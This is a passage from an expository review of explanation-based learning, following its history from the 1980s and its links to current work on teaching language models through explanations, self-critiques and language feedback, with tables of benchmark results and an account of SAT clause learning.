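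Avsian and colleagues tested this on 11 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. CounterBench has yes-or-no questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, GSM8K has school-level maths problems, and ReasonIF checks whether a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. The table gives the average change in points, compared with just asking the model to reason step by step.

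| Version | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +8.7 | +1.5 | +12.0 |
| Errors chosen at random | +3.5 | −5.7 | +2.6 |
| Explanations by GPT-4o mini, not checked | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions instead of explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| All the explanations, without a summary | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| Summary ranked in the middle | +2.8 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
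| Summary ranked last | −0.1 | −2.1 | +2.1 |

The full method used 4 to 11 explanations, and its summaries averaged 162 tokens, so they would add little to a prompt's length. Some of the gain for the smallest models may have come from better formatting. One of them initially scored 21.3% on CounterBench, far below chance, and the researchers marked answers without the required tags as wrong.

Correct solutions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the explanations did more than supply right answers. It is less clear whether checking the explanations helped. People wrote the checked ones and GPT-4o mini wrote the unchecked ones, so either the author or the checking could explain the difference.

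Summarising helped on all three benchmarks, perhaps because it removed details that mattered only to the original questions. But it was unreliable. All 50 summaries for a model came from the same explanations, yet choosing a different one could turn a gain of 8.7 points on CounterBench into a slight loss. Someone who asks a model to generalise a lesson and accepts its first attempt could easily get one of the worse summaries.

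Even the chosen lessons helped only a little on a different benchmark. The summary drawn from Qwen-7B's errors on CounterBench raised that model's score by 8.1 points on CounterBench but by only 1.45 on CLadder, another set of questions about counterfactuals. Summaries drawn from the other ten models' errors raised Qwen-7B's CLadder score by 0.1 to 2.4 points. These gains are small but consistent, so the lessons probably contained something general about counterfactuals, along with much that was specific to CounterBench.

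### Reasons or rules?

People often correct a model without saying how far the correction applies, and knowing the reason for it can both widen and narrow its scope. Suppose a user tells a model not to put emojis in emails to her boss. The rule doesn't settle whether the model may use them in chat messages to the boss, or in emails to a client. If the reason is that the boss finds emojis unprofessional, the model should probably avoid them in chat messages too. If the reason is that the boss's email program turns them into question marks, emojis are fine in chat messages but not in emails to a client who uses the same program.

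EBL took this idea further than anyone would with an ordinary correction, since the proof alone determined the scope of the rule. Its history shows that a true reason can give a rule the wrong scope. The reason can be incomplete, like Soar's explanation of why 9 was the highest number. It can also be one of several, as when a box is safe to stack on a table because it is light, but also because the table isn't fragile. People's reasons often have both faults. For example, the user who complains about the email program may also think that emojis look silly.

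In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argues that models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it well in new situations. This argument supports the training method but doesn't measure how well it works.

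Avsian and colleagues compared explanations with correct solutions, and Vasileiou and colleagues compared explaining why a test failed with reporting only that it failed. The explanation helped much more in both cases, but neither experiment compared explanations with rules. FLEx puts a summary of the explanations in the prompt, and that summary may read much like a set of rules. In RIMRULE, Gao and colleagues turned explanations into rules before storing them, and those rules still helped with unfamiliar tools.

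Reasoning at the time of use does not always help a model apply feedback selectively. When Stephan and colleagues' model first considered whether the feedback applied, it spread the feedback to fewer irrelevant requests, but it also followed it less where it was relevant. The combined score for the two hardly changed, from 0.587 to 0.578. The model seems to have become more reluctant to apply the feedback, without getting better at telling where it belonged. A model that reasons better might limit the spread to irrelevant requests without following the feedback less where it is relevant.

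A controlled comparison would train copies of one model on the same corrections. One copy would see only the rules, another the rules with their reasons, and a third the rules with irrelevant text of the same length. The test would need cases where a rule's wording and its purpose call for different behavior. If the boss switches to a program that displays emojis properly, the rule's wording still forbids them but its purpose doesn't. If a client has the faulty program, the wording allows emojis but the purpose doesn't. A model that had merely become more cautious would do better on one kind of case and worse on the other, while a model that had learned the rule's scope from the reason should improve on both.

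Even if reasons set a lesson's scope better on average, rules could still be preferable in some cases, and Anthropic's constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes ones. These rules are deliberately too broad and will sometimes forbid actions that the reasons behind them would permit. This can be acceptable when a wrong exception would do far more harm than a needless refusal, especially if users have an incentive to persuade the model that the reason doesn't apply to them.

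## Can explanations teach anything new?

Even with a perfect domain theory, an EBL program learns only what the theory already implies. The stacking rule follows from the definition of safe stacking and a few facts about weight, so anyone with the theory could have worked it out before seeing the box or the table. Zito-Wolf raised this objection in his review of Minton's book. PRODIGY could learn a wider range of rules because its theory also described the planner, but it still couldn't learn anything the theory didn't imply.

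The objection also applies to a critique that a model writes of its own answer, because the model can draw only on what it has already learned. A critique from a person or a stronger model, or one based on a failed test, can contain information the model didn't have.

### Knowing more and working faster

Dietterich (1986) made the objection precise in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, using Allen Newell's proposal to describe a computer system by what it knows and ignore how it works. At this "knowledge level", a system counts as knowing everything that follows from its beliefs, so it learns something new only if it can now infer a statement that it could not have inferred before, even with unlimited time.

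Dietterich sorted learning programs into three kinds:

| Kind of learning | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level | LEX learns when each integration step is worth taking | The program gets faster |
| Deductive knowledge-level | A user tells a database program that Homer is a man, and it can then infer that Homer is mortal | The program knows more, because a fact came in from outside |
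| Nondeductive knowledge-level | AQ11 derives general rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants | The program believes more than its examples logically imply |

LEX could already solve any solvable integral by trying every sequence of steps, so its learning produced no change at the knowledge level. The same is true of standard EBL. Dietterich wrote that a program that only makes deductions "has no source of novelty" unless it gets input from outside.

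A program that goes beyond deduction can acquire new beliefs without any input, but they may be worthless. Dietterich imagined a program that generates random sentences and believes any that don't contradict its existing beliefs. It would keep gaining beliefs, but nothing would ensure that they were true.

Flann and Dietterich (1989) pointed out in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* that some EBL programs also went beyond deduction. LEX2, a successor to LEX, explained why a certain step solved the integral of 5x². It correctly derived that the step works for any constant times a power of x, except x⁻¹. It then treated the step as the best one for all such integrals, but for 0·x⁴ it is better to multiply out the zero first. The claim that the step was best was the new part of the rule, and the proof that the step works did not support it.

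### Knowledge that takes too long to derive

Dietterich was dissatisfied with what his definition implied about chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, so by that definition a beginner who has just learned them already knows how to play perfectly, and a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. He suggested treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every game, while the other stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The second system gains knowledge, even though the grandmaster as a whole does not.

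Tadepalli and Natarajan's *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* starts from the practical value of such learning. A table of integrals and the rules for using it contain all the information needed to solve any solvable integral, but people still have to study worked solutions to get good at integration. In most domains of this kind, solving problems without learning is NP-hard and so usually impractical.

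Under one definition, a speedup counts as learning only if it changes how the running time grows with the size of the problem, so a faster computer doesn't qualify. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps before learning and n² steps afterwards. At a million steps per second, a problem of size 50 would go from taking about 36 years to taking 2.5 milliseconds. The program's knowledge already implied the answer, but before learning, the answer took too long to compute to be useful.

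### What the examples were for

If the rules are already implicit in the theory, it isn't obvious why EBL needs a training example. Etzioni's program STATIC uses no examples and analyses only the definition of a domain. Etzioni reported in *STATIC* (1991) that, in Minton's three domains, the program acquired control knowledge 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY's EBL and sped up the planner by up to three times as much.

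The rules therefore needed no facts from the examples. The examples also did some harm, because PRODIGY's explanations followed the details of its own search too closely.

Examples show which problems actually come up, which a domain theory doesn't imply. A theory of stacking blocks covers towers of every height but doesn't determine which heights a robot will meet. DYNAMIC used training problems to choose what to explain and STATIC's analysis to explain it. When some kinds of problem were much more common than others, this sped PRODIGY up almost four times as much as STATIC did. In Minton's domains, DYNAMIC's rules were close to three times as effective as those from PRODIGY's EBL, and it needed only a fraction of the training problems.

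Solved examples can also make the learning itself feasible. Tadepalli and Natarajan point out that finding an efficient method from a domain's definition alone can take impossibly long, whereas a worked solution shows one route that succeeds. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner needs only

(1/ε) × (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

solved examples. Here 2ᵈ is the number of possible problem solvers that the learner considers, ε is the share of problems on which it may fail, and δ is the acceptable chance of doing worse than that. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible solvers, a 10% failure rate and a 5% chance of doing worse, 723 examples are enough.

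### When a model is its own critic

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a modern counterpart to Dietterich's argument. Suppose a model repeatedly generates data and trains on it, with nothing coming in from outside. If P_t stands for its weights after t rounds and X for the ability it is trying to acquire, then

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Each round's data depend only on the current weights and on chance, so training on them can preserve or lose information about X but can't add any. Outside data, or a check against right answers, can add information.

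Like Dietterich's knowledge level, this inequality does not account for computation. Finding two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quick. If a model can check answers more reliably than it can find them, training on its own critiques may make it much better at finding them, even though it gains no information.

Dietterich described ordinary program improvement in similar terms. A naive sorting program might generate every possible order of a list and test each one. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders. If the programmer moves part of the test into the generator, so that it always puts the smallest number first, only 362,880 remain. Training on self-critiques likewise moves some of a model's ability to check answers into its first attempt. Song and colleagues use a programming term for this, writing that their method "compiles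 away" the need for feedback.

Self-critique can't fill gaps in what a model knows, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, rereading its answer won't supply the right one. A model's standards can also drift. In an experiment in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), a model being trained as a judge had to infer the grading criteria from each conversation, with no outside criteria to correct it. Its judgements got worse even though the outputs it was grading stayed the same.

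There is some evidence that a model can improve by criticising and evaluating its own solutions without seeing the right answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with Critique-GRPO, its average first-attempt accuracy was 2.3% higher than with ordinary GRPO, which used outside scores. The model could presumably already solve these problems some of the time. People still supplied the training problems, so, as in DYNAMIC, the model had outside information about which problems mattered.

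### Self-written and outside critiques compared

Many methods that train on self-critiques use outside information to select them. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model answer maths problems and criticise its own answers. They used the known answers to select the correct critiques, then trained the model to write them.

They compared this with critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and with imitating solutions from each source. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on the AIME 2024 maths competition.

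| Training data | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Its own solutions | 57.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| Its own critiques | 60.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o's critiques from the original work on critique fine-tuning | 44.8% | 80.0% |

Critiques from the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did not improve accuracy on one try any more than the model's own critiques did. Over 16 tries, their advantage was one problem out of 30. They helped somewhat more when the model corrected another model's answers to the same competition. The other model had originally answered 7 problems correctly. Before training, the model's corrections lowered that number to 6. After training on its own critiques, its corrections raised the number to 10, and after training on DeepSeek-R1's, to 12.

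This model may have had little left to learn from DeepSeek-R1, because its developers had already trained it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A model from another family would be a better test. The last row of the table shows that critiques from a capable outside model can also lower performance. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the brief reasoning in those critiques, since their model normally reasons at length before answering.

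### Six hundred critiques of one problem

If critiques mainly taught models new facts, a model would need critiques of many different problems. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used critiques of only one problem, which asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven stronger models criticised every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained. The table shows how different kinds of training affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

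| Training | Average over six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Imitating 600 correct solutions to the sail problem | 22.9% |
| Imitating solutions from a dataset of 40,900 examples | 28.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the sail problem | 40.2% |
| 600 critiques of solutions to the sail problem | 42.2% |

Other researchers evaluated the untrained model more carefully and scored it at 32.2%, which reduces the gain from critiques from 14.9 points to 10.0. Training on critiques took about 5 GPU-hours, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning.

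These gains can't come mainly from facts about sails. Using critiques of four different problems gave 40.1%, no better than critiques of the sail problem alone. In a separate test on logic puzzles, training on one problem about calculating times raised the model's accuracy at resolving ambiguous pronouns from 5.0% to 28.3%, while training on a pronoun problem raised it to only 24.2%. Because the starting score was so low, part of the improvement may have come from the model learning how to present its answers.

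The critiques didn't even have to be right. In the sample that Wang, Nie and colleagues print from their training data, the critic approves a solution that gives the wind speed as 12 miles per hour, claiming that this speed produces the required pressure of 32 pounds. It actually produces 27 pounds, and the right answer is about 12.7 miles per hour. One sample doesn't show how common such mistakes were, but this one got through a filter meant to remove them.

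The training most likely brought out an ability the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B, a general-purpose model, improved much less, from 17.5% to 21.7%, and results were mixed for models that were already strong at reasoning. Wang, Nie and colleagues also cite research in which random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math models, so these models seem unusually easy to improve.

The content of the critiques still had some effect. When all 100 solutions came from one model instead of ten, the average was about 38%, perhaps because the critics had fewer kinds of error to discuss. So even a critique from a stronger model can help mainly by making an existing ability more reliable.

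### When outside feedback adds something

A critique can also be more useful than a text that contains more information. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model by self-distillation, giving it either a full reference solution or a step-by-step critique of its own attempt, written by a critic whose weights stayed fixed. Training with critiques led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. Kara and Ersoy explain that a reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach throughout, so training on it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, while a critique can leave those steps alone.

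Test results add a different kind of information because they show what happened when the model's answer was tried. In programming experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, error messages and successful programs each helped in ways the other did not.

Outside feedback adds most when it tells the learner something it couldn't have discovered alone. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) compared robot-control agents that could see the criteria for success with agents that could not. Seeing the criteria helped only when they included rules that the instructions left out and that failures didn't reveal. For example, a test might require the robot to return its arms to their starting position even though the instructions don't mention it. An agent that learned only that it had failed might never guess why. When the criteria covered only what was in the instructions, both kinds of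 agent learned equally well.

### A theory of learning from feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analysed how much outside feedback can help in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, a learner repeatedly takes an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward that the learner never sees. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not always choosing the best action.

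The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each a description of the situation that determines the rewards and the feedback. If the learner is recommending films, one hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy. A "hypothesis verifier" checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far. If the user complains that a recent fantasy film was too old-fashioned, the verifier might rule out the hypothesis that the user prefers films from the 1950s, but it wouldn't establish that any remaining hypothesis was true.

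The transfer eluder dimension, a measure of learning difficulty, is roughly the number of actions that can still surprise the learner. An action can do so if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier actions about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for this one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action meets this condition. The sequence is shorter when each piece of feedback reveals more about the rewards.

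A combination lock with four ten-digit dials illustrates the effect of different kinds of feedback. The table shows the most tries a sensible learner could need, and how this number grows for a problem with L steps and S options per step.

| Feedback after a wrong try | Most tries needed for the lock | Growth of the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The lock didn't open | 10,000 | Sᴸ |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | 37 | S × L |
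| The first wrong dial and its correct digit | 5 | L |
| The whole combination | 2 | Constant |

Adding another dial multiplies the first number by ten but adds only nine to the second. In this sense, feedback can be exponentially better than reward. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the verifier can use the feedback to tell apart any hypotheses with different rewards, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from reward.

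Their algorithm, HELiX, works as follows:

1. It discards hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. The feedback then either confirms the high reward or helps to rule that hypothesis out.

Over T turns, HELiX's regret grows no faster than about

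T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d,

where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. If N and d stay fixed, the average regret per turn falls to a tenth when the number of turns rises 10,000-fold.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among those that the learner considers.
- The learner can work out what reward each action would earn under any hypothesis.
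- The learner can tell how well a hypothesis fits the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues show that small errors are tolerable, but a critic that consistently holds a false belief would violate the last assumption. The theory also assumes that the feedback comes from a source that reflects the true hypothesis, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefits from a model's critiques of itself.

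The measure also has limits. If feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the problem is trivial. Nobody can calculate the dimension for a real language model. The theory also concerns learning from feedback in the prompt, without changing any weights. A practical version of HELiX, in which a language model proposes and scores the hypotheses, did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper.

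*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes TRACE, a later, more cautious method that tests each requirement it extracts from feedback before relying on it. In a film-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when it could submit up to 20 outputs for evaluation, and 86% with up to 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48%. When the researchers corrupted the extracted requirements, TRACE was more robust than a method that simply accumulated them, provided it could still reliably detect which ones were false.

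## Why did the field move on, and where did the method survive?

By the mid-1990s, researchers had remedies for many of EBL's faults. COMPOSER could reject rules that weren't worth testing, Rete/UL could match 100,000 rules with little slowdown, and EITHER and KBANN could repair faulty theories. But interest was already fading. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, reported that machine learning researchers had lost interest in planning and problem solving since the 1980s, and that work on macro-operators had "nearly died out". Technical faults made EBL disappointing, but they don't explain why researchers left as remedies were appearing.

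### A field that measured accuracy

Langley compared the field in 1986, the first year of the journal *Machine Learning*, with the field ten years later. In 1986 most researchers recognised only a few kinds of method, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996 they also accepted neural networks, probabilistic methods, and programs that store examples and generalise only when they meet a new case. Meanwhile the range of tasks had narrowed, mostly to simple classification and reinforcement learning of simple behaviours.

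Langley gives some reasons for the change in a footnote, without numbers to support them. The UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, had made classification experiments very easy to run. Companies interested in data mining rewarded the same kind of work. The mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques, also attracted many people.

The repository put EBL at a disadvantage. A typical dataset is a table with a row for each example, a column for each feature, and a column for the right answer. Researchers compared programs by the share of new rows they classified correctly. Few of these tables came with a domain theory (the promoter data was an exception), so an EBL researcher would first have had to write one. Even then, a program that EBL had only made faster would have scored no better than before.

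Thomas Dietterich, who edited the journal for part of this period, remembers a change in what counted as success. In *Machine Learning*, a series of interviews about the field's history, he told Mitchell that early researchers believed each learning problem had one right answer, expressed as a logical statement. If a program found a different statement that fitted the data equally well, they thought it had failed. To judge a program this way, they had to know the answer in advance, so most of them worked on toy problems.

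Dietterich dates the change from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which allowed a program to make some errors, and occasionally to fail completely, as long as it was usually close to right. Researchers gradually adopted separate test sets, which measure accuracy on examples that the program hasn't seen. EBL's main attraction had been that it could prove its rules, but test accuracy doesn't measure whether a rule has been proved. Langley later regretted the effects of this practice, but according to Dietterich he had helped to establish it by pushing for stricter testing.

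### Other explanations for the decline

The datasets can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning flourished without them. Also, not all the missing research had stopped. Langley says that work on learning in language, vision and planning had grown, but much of it came from specialists in those subjects who didn't call themselves machine learning researchers. In planning, specialists and machine learning researchers did about equal amounts. Counting papers in machine learning journals would therefore make the decline look larger than it was.

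Another explanation is the labour of writing theories. Mitchell co-wrote EBL's standard definition. In his lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), he says that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and discovered about a decade ago that training them was easier and worked much better. EBL was a learning method, but it needed hand-written knowledge. This explanation also fits the fate of expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules. According to Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, enthusiasm for them drove interest in AI to its 20th-century peak in the 1980s.

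However, if the general superiority of training became clear only about a decade ago, it can't have persuaded people to leave EBL in the 1990s. They had narrower evidence at the time. For example, Dietterich recalls the excitement over neural networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten digits on cheques and envelopes. The networks didn't need a domain theory of handwriting, which nobody had.

Statistical methods also had a technical advantage. Mitchell calls their arrival in the 1990s a "sea change" and gives the example of graphical models, which represent how likely things are and how they depend on one another. Such a model can combine a patient's smoking with an abnormal X-ray to estimate the probability of lung cancer. A proof from if-then rules either reaches the conclusion that the patient has cancer or does not. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks did not initially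 drive AI's move towards probability.

The best-supported reasons are that theories were laborious to write and made uncertainty hard to express, because these also explain the soybean and promoter results, where strict rules did badly until learning from data improved them. The evidence that datasets and funding influenced the field comes mainly from people who were there. Their accounts are plausible, but they had taken sides in the field whose history they were explaining.

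### Did bad experiments make EBL look worse?

EBL's reputation also depended on experiments that were hard to interpret. In *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991) used invented running times for five problems to show that changing only the time limit could make the same program appear to gain or lose from learning. They counted each unsolved problem as if it had taken exactly the time allowed.

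| Time limit per problem | Total without learning | Total with EBL | Apparent effect of EBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.975 seconds | 19% more time |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.476 seconds | 16% more time |
| 3 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 3.613 seconds | 20% less time |
| Long enough to solve everything | 7.5 seconds | 3.613 seconds | 52% less time |

The fifth problem causes most of the difference. It takes 6 seconds without learning and about 1.1 seconds with it, but with a 1-second limit, both programs fail and are recorded as taking 1 second. Leaving out the unsolved problems makes the comparison worse, because it excludes the hard problems on which EBL helps most. On the three problems that both programs solve within a second, EBL takes 62% more time.

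Counting steps of search instead of seconds favours EBL, because it ignores the extra time each step takes when the program has more rules to test. The choice of problems also matters. Several studies used theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's book on the foundations of mathematics. Segre and colleagues considered these close to a worst case for EBL, because in that kind of logic whatever is true of one statement letter is true of every other. Storing the proved theorems therefore works almost as well as generalising from explanations.

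Segre and colleagues used invented figures, but they report that at least one part of their real data behaved the same way. They did not conclude that earlier findings were wrong. The biases ran in both directions, and the choice of time limit could not account for Soar's expensive chunks, because Tambe and colleagues had measured the matching directly. Poor experiments may have made EBL's value harder to establish, but there is little evidence that EBL was succeeding and the experiments failed to show it.

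### Clause learning

A close relative of EBL became standard in SAT solvers, which engineers use for tasks such as checking chip designs. A SAT solver looks for a way to make each of many variables true or false so that a list of constraints, called clauses, all hold. Suppose a customer is choosing parts for a computer under these constraints:

- The graphics card needs the large power supply.
- The large power supply needs an extra fan.
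- The fast processor, the large power supply and the extra fan won't all fit.

The solver might proceed as follows:

1. It chooses the fast processor, which forces nothing else.
2. It chooses a red case, which also forces nothing.
3. It chooses the graphics card. This forces the large power supply, which forces the extra fan. The processor, power supply and fan won't all fit, so the solver has reached a conflict.
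4. It explains the conflict by working backwards. The fan is there only because of the power supply, so the solver drops the fan from the explanation. The processor and the power supply remain.
5. Only one of these, the power supply, resulted from the latest choice, so the solver stops there. It adds a new clause, that the fast processor and the large power supply can't go together.
6. It returns to the point where it had chosen only the processor. The new clause now rules out the large power supply, and so the graphics card too.

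With A for the processor, P for the power supply and F for the fan, step 4 combines two clauses into a third:

(¬A ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬F) and (¬P ∨ F) give (¬A ∨ ¬P)

The solver ignores the red case, just as the stacking program ignored the colours of the box and the table. The new clause also rules out any other part that needs the large power supply, so it applies beyond the conflict that produced it. Without the clause, a solver that had made 20 irrelevant yes-or-no choices between choosing the processor and choosing the graphics card might have to rediscover the conflict for each of the 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. For some families of problems, search without learning takes exponentially more steps than a solver that learns clauses and makes good choices.

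A clause of this kind is easy to test because it mentions particular parts rather than variables such as x and y. It can match in only one way, whereas one of Soar's chunks could match in hundreds. Solvers save further work by watching just two terms of each clause, because a clause can't force the value of any term while two of its terms are undecided.

The number of clauses is still a problem. A solver that meets 5,000 conflicts a second would learn 18 million clauses in an hour, so solvers regularly delete learned clauses. Glucose, a solver from 2009, ranks each clause by how many different choices produced its terms. It never deletes clauses that connect only two choices, like the one about the processor and the power supply. Each time it deletes, it discards about half of the learned clauses, starting with those that connect the most choices. Deletion can't make an answer wrong, because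 every learned clause follows from the original ones. At worst, the solver has to learn the same clause again.

Programs were already recording the reasons for failed choices in the 1970s, so clause learning did not simply descend from EBL. *Conflict Generalisation in ASP* (Taupe, Weinzierl and Friedrich, 2020) treats the two as separate techniques and combines them in solvers for answer set programming, a related way of stating problems in logic. An ordinary learned clause concerns the particular objects in one problem, so it is of no use in the next. The paper uses EBL to replace those objects with variables, so that the clause can be used on other problems.

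In one example, the solver has to put people's belongings into cabinets and the cabinets into rooms. No room may contain two people's things. The solver often broke this rule, and by explaining the conflicts it learned that no cabinet in a room may contain two people's things. Every cabinet has to be in some room, so a further proof can remove the mention of rooms, which leaves the constraint that no cabinet may contain two people's things. A human expert had earlier added this constraint by hand.

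With learned constraints, solvers could handle up to 64% more of these configuration problems. But using variables again also brought back some of the old problems. Many solvers begin by writing out each constraint for every relevant combination of objects, and the learned constraints sometimes slowed this stage. There were also far too many possible constraints to keep, so Taupe and colleagues generalised only from the most frequent conflicts.

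They also cite a 1988 finding that, in logic programming, EBL is equivalent to partial evaluation, which rewrites a program to run faster with the same results. To that extent, EBL also survived as partial evaluation.

### Storing plans instead of rules

A program can also reduce matching by consulting its learned knowledge less often. Ihrig and Kambhampati (1997), in *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures*, describe a planner that looks up its past experience only once per problem, at the start. It stores the sequence of decisions that led to each plan, repeats those decisions on a similar problem, and tries to extend the result to cover whatever is new.

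Sometimes the old decisions lead nowhere. Suppose the planner has stored a plan for flying one package to an airport, and a new problem includes a second package. If planes can't visit the same airport twice and the second package is not on the stored route, no extension of the old plan will work. The planner then does the following:

1. It explains why each attempt to extend the plan failed, and works backwards to the features of the problem that were responsible.
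2. It combines these into a reason, which here is roughly that another package needs to reach the same destination but is not already there, in the plane, or on its route.
3. It abandons the old decisions and searches for a plan that works.
4. It stores the part of the new plan that deals with the conflicting goals, and attaches it to the old plan together with the reason.

Before the planner next reuses the old plan, it checks whether the reason applies, and if so it uses the newer plan instead. The explanation limits where a lesson applies, which is how EBL was supposed to work from the beginning.

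The planner also keeps its store small by saving a plan for each single goal, and one for several goals together only when the separate plans turn out to conflict. In one artificial domain, where a special goal conflicts with each of n others, it needs at most 2n + 1 plans. For n = 20 that is 41 plans, whereas saving one for every combination of three goals would take 1,330.

Ihrig and Kambhampati tested the planner on deliveries among six cities, with 30 test problems of each size and a limit of 500 seconds per problem.

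| Goals per problem | Solved without stored plans | Solved after 120 training problems | Total time after training | Part spent on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 100% | 22 seconds | 0.88 seconds |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 375 seconds | 1 second |
| 6 | 0% | 93% | 1,244 seconds | 3 seconds |

Retrieval took very little of the time. The paper gives a total of 15,000 seconds for the five- and six-goal problems without stored plans, but this is only the time limit multiplied by 30, a practice that Segre and colleagues criticised. The share of problems solved is more informative, and the true time saving was probably larger than the totals suggest.

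They then compared their planner with UCPOP+EBL, which explains its failures in a similar way but turns the explanations into search-control rules, as PRODIGY did, and tests those rules at every step of the search. On 30 block-stacking problems, the planner with stored plans improved after only 10 training problems. UCPOP+EBL never improved much, because it spent more and more time matching rules, which cancelled out the time the rules saved.

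This supports the idea of matching less often, though the two systems also used different underlying planners. Ihrig and Kambhampati acknowledge that discarding rules or using a faster matcher could have helped the rule-based system. A teaching slide about UCPOP+EBL, *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, recommends keeping usage statistics and pruning useless rules. It also mentions a different weakness, which is that most search branches ended at a depth limit and gave the program no logical failure to explain.

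### What the survivors have in common

Researchers also used EBL in parsing, the analysis of sentences into their grammatical parts. Starting with Rayner in 1988, they used it to derive specialised grammars that were faster than a general one but covered fewer sentences. In *Explanation-Based Learning of Data-Oriented Parsing*, Sima'an kept a full parser to handle what the learned patterns missed.

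These successes suggest that EBL does well when the domain theory is exact, matching is cheap, and the program regularly deletes what it has learned. Checked against the cases, only part of this holds:

| Use | Is the theory exact? | Is matching cheap? | What keeps the store small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause learning | Yes | Yes, since clauses have no variables | Regular deletion |
| Constraints for new problems | Yes | Not always | Generalising only from frequent conflicts |
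| Stored plans | Yes, but explanations ignore depth limits | Yes, since the planner retrieves plans only at the start | Saving combined plans only after a failure |
| Parsing | No, since patterns can be merely reliable | Yes, since patterns are short sequences of symbols | Learning only frequent patterns |

Only clause learning relies on regular deletion. The others are selective about what they store, except Soar, which has lasted without either practice, thanks partly to faster matching. The programme of the University of Michigan's *45th Soar Workshop* includes a talk on giving language-model agents a Soar-like ability to compile knowledge. The theory does not always have to be exact. A parser can tolerate an occasional bad pattern, but a SAT solver that learned one false clause could declare a solvable problem impossible.

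PRODIGY had exact theories, deleted rules that slowed it down and ran faster as a result, but its method never became standard in the way that clause learning did. One difference is that a SAT solver can use a new clause moments later on the same problem, whereas PRODIGY's rules helped only if future problems resembled its training problems. Another is that competitions rank SAT solvers largely by how many problems they solve within a time limit, so any learning that shortens the search improves the score. Machine learning researchers were by then comparing accuracy on tables of data, which did not measure how fast a planner ran.
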